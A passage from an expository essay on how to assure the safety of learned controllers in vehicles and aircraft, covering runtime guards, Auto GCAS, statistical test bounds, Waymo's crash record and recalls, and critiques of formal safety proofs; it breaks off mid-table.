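where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it is zero and may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross.

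For the car, ignoring the delay, $h$ can be the distance that would remain after a full stop, $d - v^2/2b$. The condition then becomes a limit on the acceleration $a$:

$$a \;\le\; b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the guard would still let a car holding 20 m/s on the dry road accelerate at up to 4 m/s² when it is 100 metres from the obstacle. At 73 metres the car may no longer speed up, at 53 metres it must brake by at least 3 m/s², and at 33 metres it must brake fully. The filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe intervene gradually because they pick the permitted command closest to the main controller's own.

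The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders can run their own programs on a swarm of small robots over the internet, uses such a filter. Its operators rely on the filter to change any command that would make robots collide, rather than verifying the programs. The robots' motion is simple enough for the operators to work out the safe set in advance, which would be much harder for an aircraft.

### Guards that adapt to the road

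A guard that always assumed a wet road would have prevented the crash in the braking example, but on a dry road it would brake 33 metres too early. Feng and colleagues address this with a shield that becomes less restrictive as it gathers data. In one version of their train example, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$. The unknown $\theta$ could represent the effectiveness of the brakes, and $\varphi$ a constant slope. The guard relies only on the braking rate

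$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi},$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower limit on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ an upper limit on $\varphi$, both calculated from measurements.

For the car, with $B = 6$ m/s², initial limits of $\underline{\theta} = 0.6$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.6$ m/s² give a guaranteed braking rate of 3 m/s², so the guard acts at 77 metres. If measurements later tighten the limits to 0.9 and 0.4, the guaranteed rate rises to 5 m/s² and the distance falls to 50 metres. The measurements are noisy, so the limits could be wrong, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

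It also assumes that $\theta$ and $\varphi$ stay constant, so measurements from dry asphalt could make the guard too permissive on ice. Feng and colleagues can handle some changes, such as a slope that varies along the track, if they know a limit on how quickly it varies, but the change at the edge of an icy patch might exceed any such limit.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models instead. Its software permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards a model when observations contradict it. With one model for a dry road and another for a wet one, the car would keep to the 77-metre limit until its measured braking ruled out the wet road. The software can also choose actions that help rule out models. The guarantee holds on the real machine only if one of the candidates is accurate and every state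 offers an action that is safe under all the remaining models.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The main precedent in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), involves no machine learning. It protects US fighter aircraft whose pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. It guards a human pilot instead of a learned controller, and its backup is a fixed manoeuvre. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the software uses GPS and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. It takes over when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a safety margin. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

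In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS began the recovery, which ended less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Under the first rule, it must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Under the second, it must not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study of its development predicted that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when no crash was imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

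To decide when an automatic recovery is a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery is nuisance-free if it starts with less time than that to spare, where zero means the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

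These totals depend partly on judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft.

A count of saves also omits unnecessary fly-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The tests are more informative. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and typical, the failure rate is probably below about one in 560, at 95% confidence. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground.

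Auto GCAS is good evidence that users can accept a guard that takes control at the last moment. The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Auto GCAS is weaker evidence about cars, partly because it avoids the ground, which does not move and which the Air Force can map in advance.

### A network with its mistakes stored beside it

Engineers have tried another kind of guard against collisions between aircraft. ACAS X, a new warning system, gives pilots advice on avoiding other aircraft. Its designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but doesn't reproduce it perfectly. In an earlier study of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, two networks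 matched the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center keep the network and store corrections for its mistakes. They compare its output with the full lookup table at every grid point and, wherever the two differ, save the table's answer in a much smaller table. In flight, the software checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. A worse network needs more corrections, which makes the combined system larger but no less accurate at the grid points.

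The method was tested on two simplified open-source systems, one that advises pilots to turn and another that advises them to climb or descend. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each. The networks matched at least 97% of the data on their own and 100% with the stored corrections. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turning and more than 10 times smaller for climbing and descending.

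The 100% figure applies only at grid points, and an aircraft will usually be between them. The earlier study verified whole regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The full tables for ACAS X are up to 10,000 times larger than those Christensen and colleagues compressed. The network's agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice always prevents a collision.

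A Safety Net is attractive for aviation because engineers can find and correct the controller's mistakes on the grid before the first flight. But it needs a correct answer for every state it checks. Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they don't have such answers, so most learned controllers for robots and vehicles could not use a Safety Net.

### States without a backup

A guard is useless in a state where no backup works. Auto GCAS cannot recover an aircraft that is flying too slowly. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision from behind.

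The network that Demir and colleagues trained to recover a jet trainer is even harder to guard. It takes over after the aircraft has left normal flight, when the aircraft may already be outside the safe set of any trusted backup. The obvious backup is the classical controller, but the network is useful because it did better than that controller in these situations.

Supporters of runtime assurance reply that a guard should act early enough to keep the machine out of states with no backup. This works if the machine starts in the safe set and nothing outside the model pushes it out. However, it may also rule out manoeuvres that a skilled controller could fly safely. Adding more backup manoeuvres can make the guard less restrictive. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, considers nine manoeuvres, and such software can wait until the last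 workable one is about to become unusable before using it. Acting early suits ordinary flying and driving, but it doesn't help much with upset recovery, where the learned controller is itself the last resort.

### Guards that intervene too often

The harm from a needless intervention depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. If the doors reopen for no reason, passengers lose a few seconds or take the stairs, so engineers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. But an unnecessary fly-up by Auto GCAS can ruin a fighter pilot's mission.

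Adaptive shields and barrier functions can reduce unnecessary or abrupt interventions. Training can also help. Krasowski and colleagues found that performance improved when they subtracted reward each time the guard engaged, which encourages the network to avoid situations where the guard has to act. Auto GCAS also lets pilots choose smaller safety margins for low flying. These replies are fairly convincing because engineers can measure how often a guard intervenes and adjust the guard, but smaller margins and an off switch both reduce protection.

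### Errors in sensing

The braking calculation assumed that the guard had the obstacle's correct position. If the car's camera misses a pedestrian, both the learned controller and a guard that uses the same camera will treat the road as clear. The guard may then let the car hit the pedestrian while still following its rule.

Engineers can allow for small errors by adding a margin, but a margin doesn't help when an obstacle is missing from the data. If the measured distance could be wrong by 2 metres and the speed by 1 m/s, the dry-road guard should act at about 49 metres instead of 43.

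Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because the pilot and the guard can fail for different reasons. A pilot in cloud may stop noticing that the aircraft is banking because the inner ear has become used to the movement, but this has no effect on GPS or a terrain map. A guard for a learned controller could also use separate sensors, such as radar if the controller relies on cameras. The guard and controller would then be less likely to fail together, though very bad weather can affect more than one kind of sensor.

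The guard can also check its own inputs for problems such as missing signals or implausible values. In Auto GCAS, these checks are meant to stop a navigation fault from making the software roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. When they find a fault, Auto GCAS disengages and the pilot keeps flying. A driverless car has no human driver to take over, so it needs another way to stop safely when its sensors are damaged or unreliable. Engineers have to measure how often all its sensors would miss the same pedestrian, because a proof about braking can't establish that.

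## The case for judging controllers by tests and operating record

Engineers can learn how often a car's sensors miss a pedestrian only by measuring it, and some of them think the same is true of the safety of the whole vehicle. They want developers to test a controller in many situations, set out the results in a reasoned argument, and then introduce the controller on public roads a few vehicles at a time. They think a theorem about a simplified model of a car adds little, because the simplification tends to leave out the things that cause crashes.

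Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, write that methods for building controllers with guarantees usually fail beyond simple scenarios. The criticism comes partly from within the field, since Lahijanian also co-wrote the work on polynomial certificates. Most controllers that researchers have proved safe receive only a few exact numbers, such as position and speed. A proof for a car that steers by camera would need a mathematical description of every image a street could produce. A tester doesn't need that description to put a dummy pedestrian in the road and see whether the car stops.

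Testers can also search deliberately for failures. Software by Elimelech and colleagues starts with one simulated scene and changes it a little at a time until the car breaks its specification, re-running only part of the drive after each change. In tests on a simulated car whose neural controller had to avoid obstacles, this worked better than the other search methods they tried. Such a search is good at finding faults, but when it finds none, testers still can't estimate a failure rate from it, because its scenes aren't a random sample of those the car will meet.

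Even modest trials can expose a poor system before it reaches the public. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

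### What a clean record proves

Showing that a good system is good takes much longer. Let $p$ be the probability that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ of them all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ clean runs can rule out any $p$ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

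If a controller completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. One failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. Bounds from sampled runs hold only for conditions like those of the test.

The usual aviation target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

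Less serious failures have less demanding targets. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The pilots are also watching for the sign, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 flight hours. After allowing for flight length, the number of signs and the other parts that could fail, Pai derives a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the learned sign detector. By the $3/n$ rule, 15,000 independent approaches without a miss would support that limit, and that much testing is realistic.

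### An approval rule for landing controllers

A developer who has run only a hundred tests still has to decide what to do next. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision and tries it on learned controllers that land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle in two dimensions. A run counts as a safe landing only if the vehicle touches down near the right spot, slowly enough, nearly level and on both legs; otherwise it counts as a failure, regardless of the reward it earned.

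They begin by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update that belief after each run. With $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the belief about the true success rate $p$ becomes a standard distribution called $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$, and the number that matters is

$$q \;=\; \mathbb{P}\big(p \ge 0.95 \,\big|\, s, f\big),$$

the probability that the controller lands safely at least 95% of the time. The rule approves the controller if $q$ is at least 0.95, rejects it if $q$ is 0.05 or less, and otherwise asks for another run. It allows no decision before 30 runs, and testing stops at 100.

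Jiang and Yang applied the rule to twelve versions of their controllers, saved at different stages of training with two standard algorithms. They rejected nine, approved one, and were still undecided about the other two after 100 runs. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. A tester who only compared that figure with the 95% requirement would have approved it, but $q$ was only 0.57. More training didn't always help. One algorithm's success rate rose to 94.1% after seven million training steps and then fell to 87.2% after eight million.

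The approved controller succeeded in 99% of its landings, and Jiang and Yang report that it passed at run 74. That number is odd because, by their formula, a controller passes at run 58 with no failures and at run 92 with one.

The study has acknowledged limits. The simulator is crude, and the result holds only for the mix of conditions sampled and doesn't cover the worst case. The study also didn't check how often the rule approves controllers that it shouldn't. Checking after every run gives a marginal controller several chances to pass. One that lands safely 94.9% of the time, just short of the 95% requirement, would be approved in about 7% of attempts. That requirement also allows one bad landing in twenty, which no airline would accept. The study offers a useful way to state how little a short test shows, but whether simulated runs should count as tests at all is a separate question.

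### Driverless taxis

Robotaxis provide the largest body of evidence for judging controllers by their operating record. They have no reach-avoid proof, so their record shows how safe a company can make its vehicles without one, but not whether a proof would have made them safer still.

The newest comparison with human drivers is by Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates the taxis. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison is limited to surface streets and includes crashes regardless of fault.

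| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, even with so few crashes. If Waymo had been lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%.

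A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, carries more weight than a company's assessment of its own product. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so a raw count would have made the robotaxis look worse than they are. The researchers found 64 such police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, though the mileage figures still came from Waymo.

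The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Against their benchmark, Waymo's reported San Francisco injury rate would be about 47% lower than the human rate, instead of 90% lower. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because its rate includes minor injuries that would never reach a police report. Both benchmarks are defensible, and Waymo has the lower injury rate under either.

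Empty taxis also lower Waymo's injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo replies that an airbag fires whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag fired fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Other critics object to the comparison with an average driver. The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and Teoh and colleagues accept part of it. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans used a stricter standard, New York's professional drivers, and concluded that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was one and a half times theirs. The researchers have since retracted that safety analysis because of discrepancies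 in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's article about the report, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). The analysis also relied on only three Waymo crashes, too few to establish a difference of that size. Comparing robotaxis with professionals is still a good idea, but Waymo says that nobody publishes the data needed to do it.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week at the time, and its mileage has grown greatly since. Human drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). To show that it is no worse, Waymo would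 therefore need about 300 million miles with no deaths, by the $3/n$ rule, or 470 million with one. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

No one can do these calculations for Waymo's competitors because they don't release comparable mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system for collecting data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion." Judging controllers by their operating records requires regulators to make companies keep and publish those records.

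### The safety case

A system has no driverless crash record before its first driverless ride, so developers justify that ride with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some regulators require a safety case.

The argument starts from one claim, for example that a delivery drone is acceptably safe over one suburb in winds of up to 8 metres per second. The developer lists the hazards, such as striking a person or losing power, and makes a smaller claim about each. Each smaller claim needs a test, a criterion for passing it, and the results. For the drone, the tests might include trial flights in gusty weather, measurements of how often its camera misses a person, and battery inspections. A proof can also be evidence for one of the claims, with its assumptions listed as further claims that somebody has to check.

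The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo says it tests each new combination of software and hardware against set criteria before release, then uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked.

This method suits camera-driven vehicles because it can combine different kinds of evidence. Its weakness is that the developer usually chooses which hazards to consider and what evidence to use. If nobody thinks of a hazard, no claim covers it, so nobody tests for it. Outside reviewers can find some of these gaps. Trials by Liu and colleagues, for example, found previously unknown unsafe situations for Autoware.Universe.

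### Rare events and new software

Supporters of formal proof reply that testing is weakest against the rarest failures, which are often the worst. Under the $3/n$ rule, the rarer a failure is, the more failure-free testing it takes to show that it is that rare. Retraining a controller adds to the problem, because the old miles count only to the extent that the new controller behaves like the old one. In the worst case, $n$ goes back to zero. A verifier, however, can check a new version of a small controller in seconds.

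Waymo's statistics combine miles from many software releases. The company says separating them would leave too little data on each release. The total could therefore look excellent even if the latest release had a new fault.

One of Waymo's repairs may have fallen short. The company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that by 17 November 2025 it had corrected software that could let its taxis pass stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. According to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents that NHTSA had identified came after the correction. Opening a query does not establish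 that the repair failed, and a growing fleet will have more incidents even at a constant rate. Crash statistics would barely reflect such a problem, because passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash.

New surroundings can matter as much as new software. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo taxis had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that days later Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Waymo's crash comparison gave no evidence about freeways, because all 271 million miles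 in it were on surface streets.

A proof might not have prevented any of this. Someone would have had to write a specification that covered school buses, traffic cones and police officers' hand signals, and the car would have had to recognise them through its cameras. A company that left these situations out of its tests could easily have left them out of its specification too.

### Staged deployment

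Those who favour testing address rare events by limiting how many people a hidden fault can reach. A company starts with a few vehicles in easy conditions and expands only while the record stays good. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet that has driven $n$ miles without a failure should have no more than about three failures, on average, in its next $n$ miles. If the company adds only a tenth as many miles, the limit falls to about 0.3. It can also limit the reach of faults in new software by sending each release to a small part of the fleet first.

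The limit stays at three however far the fleet has already driven, so doubling the mileage always carries some risk. Companies may also do much more than double their mileage. According to the mileage figures that Teoh and colleagues use, Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023, after fewer than a million in the three years before. Waymo had other evidence, including supervised driving and simulation, but its driverless record alone could not have justified that increase.

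California's freeway ban reversed one step of a staged deployment. The regulator barred the taxis from freeways but let them keep running elsewhere. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. The school bus problem is less reassuring, because a year after the correction the regulator was still asking whether it had worked.

Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying vehicles slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. If the vehicles really are safer from the start, this is a serious argument against requiring a proof that nobody yet knows how to produce for city traffic.

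Staged deployment works best when early mistakes are frequent and mild. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph, so its engineers can learn from many minor collisions before a serious one. Engineers get few such chances with a controller that recovers an aircraft from a stall, because its first failure in service could kill everyone aboard.

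## The case that guarantees create risks of their own

Some critics think that a guarantee could add to the danger even for the controllers that seem like the best candidates for a proof, those that have to work the first time with people aboard. They worry that the guarantee changes what people believe about a machine and what they do with it, though they don't dispute the mathematics. They make four separate arguments for this, and one can accept some and reject others.

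### What people hear in the word "provable"

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and that nobody can fully describe the physical world as such a system. One of its examples is Perseverance, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis cited in the paper attributes about 20% of the total risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

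Someone who hears that engineers "formally verified" the lander may assume much more than they proved. This misunderstanding causes harm only if people take "provably safe" as a promise about what a machine will do and then act on it, for example by skipping an inspection. It is plausible that people take the phrase this way. A headline such as Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* omits the assumptions behind a guarantee. Companies also market self-driving technology as a safety improvement (Koopman, 2023, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*), although the vehicles now on the road have no reach-avoid proofs. It is harder to establish whether people then act on what they hear, because almost all the evidence on over-reliance comes from automation without such proofs.

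Even people who know the subject can overstate what a proof guarantees. The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* discusses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye published with proofs. Its author meant to make only narrow claims, but the essay originally stated that if all cars obeyed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A reader objected that a slippery road could also lead to an accident, and the author changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents". The change matters a great deal because a car that is never to blame can still hit a child who runs into the road.

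In the same discussion, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich wrote that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a car's estimates of its own uncertainty would have to be perfect even for things it had never encountered. The author agreed in general and added "modulo assumptions" to the essay's title, meaning that the proof holds only if its assumptions do. This is probably the best answer to the problem of wording. Researchers keep their proofs, state the assumptions alongside them, and measure progress by how many assumptions they can remove. This works well in a technical paper, but another participant had suggested similar wording when the term "provable safety" was new and regretted that it never caught on.

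Dickson is less fair to his opponents when he writes that most of them expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Dalrymple and colleagues, whom he counts among them, accept a proved limit on the probability of harm. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of two papers that Dickson criticises, replies in a comment on the essay that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. That is a good answer for a spacecraft about to dock, but it helps less with a car on a city street, because engineers can't control how cyclists behave. Dickson expects verification to make cars and drones safer, and objects only to calling the result a guarantee about the world.

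### A certificate that nobody has checked

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a label that can lead readers to expect too much. They train controllers to reach a goal safely with at least a chosen probability, using as little energy or effort as possible. Their motivating example is a vehicle carrying goods through a warehouse without hitting the workers. They define a "reach-avoid probability certificate" as any function that never exceeds the true probability of safe arrival. Žikelić and colleagues also used a certificate, but a verifier had to check it before they claimed a guarantee. Pan and colleagues' definition requires the bound to be true but doesn't require anyone to have checked it.

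Their theorem shows how to obtain such a function. It concerns the exact solution $V$ of the equation

$$V(x) \;=\; \max\big\{h(x),\; \min\{g(x),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\}\big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The function $h$ equals a constant $M$ in the unsafe set and $-M$ everywhere else, while $g$ equals $-M$ in the target and is positive everywhere else. As a result, $V$ is $-M$ at the target and $M$ in the unsafe set, and these values fade with each step back from them. If $V(x)$ is negative, the theorem gives

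$$\mathbb{P}(\text{safe arrival from } x) \;\ge\; -\frac{V(x)}{M}.$$

This lower bound is valid, but it can be far below the true probability. If a controller always arrives safely after exactly 700 steps, its true probability of doing so is 100%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the bound is $0.999^{700}$, or about 50%.

Training with such a cautious number made the controllers more costly to run. Pan and colleagues therefore divide it by a correction factor $\phi(x)$, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, where $T$ is the number of steps to the goal:

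$$\hat{p}(x) \;=\; -\frac{V(x)}{M\,\phi(x)}.$$

For the 700-step controller, $\phi$ is also about 0.50, so the estimate is 100%, which is correct. But the paper states that $\hat{p}$ "is not a certified probability bound". During training, neural networks estimate both $V$ and $\phi$, and an error in either can push the result above the true probability. For example, if $-V/M$ is 0.45 and $\phi$ is 0.50, the estimate is 90%, but if the network puts $\phi$ at 0.45 instead, the estimate becomes 100%.

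The software uses this estimate to decide where the controller is likely enough to succeed that it can focus on reducing cost. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues set the required probability at only 0.5. On two simulated tasks without random disturbances, their controllers reached the goal in 78.49% and 88.67% of runs. The most similar earlier method, with the same amount of training, reached it in 62.29% and 73.98%. On two tasks with random noise in the commands, the new method succeeded in about 80% and 94% of runs. The improvements are clear, and costs also fell, but these are measured success rates, and nobody checked the trained networks against the theorem.

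Pan and colleagues are open about all of this. They prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for their substitute objective, which they describe as a practical approximation. But a warehouse manager who reads only the summary, with its "certificates" and "consistently higher reach-avoid satisfaction rates", might assume that every trained controller comes with a checked guarantee. In their impact statement, they mention possible uses in decision-making under uncertainty, see no ethical concerns beyond those common to reinforcement learning research, and name no particular risk. This is understandable for an algorithm that they tested only in simulation, but whoever builds the warehouse vehicle will have to explain what the theorem covers.

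### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, argues that engineers concentrate too much on stopping components from failing. Software and autonomy have introduced new causes of accidents, and in many of these accidents every component works as designed. When lithium batteries caught fire on the Boeing 787, software shut down electronics, including the ventilation, so the crew couldn't direct smoke out of the cabin. The software met all its requirements. Some rental cars had software that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, presumably to stop thieves from towing them. The software disabled the cars during a ferry crossing, and nobody could drive them off at the port.

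Although neither example involves a learned controller or a reach-avoid proof, the software in both met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have helped. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program verification, conceded in 1996 that most failures of large programs came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

Delivery drones that are each proven safe could still fail when they meet. Suppose two companies each prove that their drone will keep ten metres from other aircraft and will land on the pad whenever it is free. Both drones arrive together, and each waits for the other to leave until its battery runs down. Both proofs are correct, but neither company considered meeting another drone that was also programmed to give way.

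Existing proofs have had gaps of this kind. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the rule in RSS for how closely a car may follow another. People wrote the rule by hand, so it isn't a learned controller. If we ignore any acceleration before the following car reacts, the required gap is

$$d \;=\; \max\Big\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\},$$

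where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are their braking rates, and $\rho$ is the reaction time. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, one metre apart. The front car brakes at 5 m/s², and the rear car responds half a second later by braking at 8 m/s². The rear car needs about 52 metres to stop and the front car 62.5, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car would gain 1.7 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so the two would collide. The impact would be gentle, at about 2 m/s, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a similar collision can happen when the rear car approaches much faster. Such cases lay outside the scope of the original analysis.

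They corrected the formula by requiring the rear car to stay behind at every moment. One reply to Leveson's argument is that outsiders can find and repair a mistake in a written specification, as they did here. Another is that a reach-avoid guarantee already has much of the form she recommends. She wants engineers to enforce limits on how the whole system behaves, instead of only making its parts more reliable, and an unsafe set is such a limit. Her kind of analysis can help engineers decide what belongs in the unsafe set.

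Safety proofs also hold only under narrow, declared conditions. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe gaps ranging from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. A car that always kept the longest gap would be impractical on a dry road. They propose dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, into many small parts and proving a safe gap for each. The car then has to determine which part it is in. They acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but this approach confines it to that step.

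These replies work for hazards that somebody has thought of. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical, but the difficulty arises even if they are only practical. A reader of Dickson's essay gives the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. A programmer can prove that the program behaves as intended, but ruling out harm elsewhere would require describing every way other systems can break. The formal-methods researcher John Rushby drew a related distinction at a panel on verification, writing in *Safety, Dependability, Fault Tolerance And Verification* (2005) that a system "doesn't have to be correct, it has to be safe". A proof can therefore be strong evidence about known hazards but give no reason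 to think that the list of hazards is complete.

### Safer flights and more injuries

A guarantee may also persuade a company to use a machine more often or in riskier places. The argument assumes that the guarantee removes an obstacle to expansion, that the company profits from expanding, and that use grows faster than the risk per hour falls. Philip Koopman told the US Congress that self-driving companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). He was talking about vehicles without reach-avoid proofs, but a company with such a proof faces the same commercial pressure.

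Suppose a company flies parcels over farmland. It then obtains a guarantee for a new controller that crashes a tenth as often as the old one, and uses the guarantee to get permission to fly over a town. A crash there is five times as likely to injure someone, and the company flies ten times as many hours.

| | Farmland, no guarantee | Town, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
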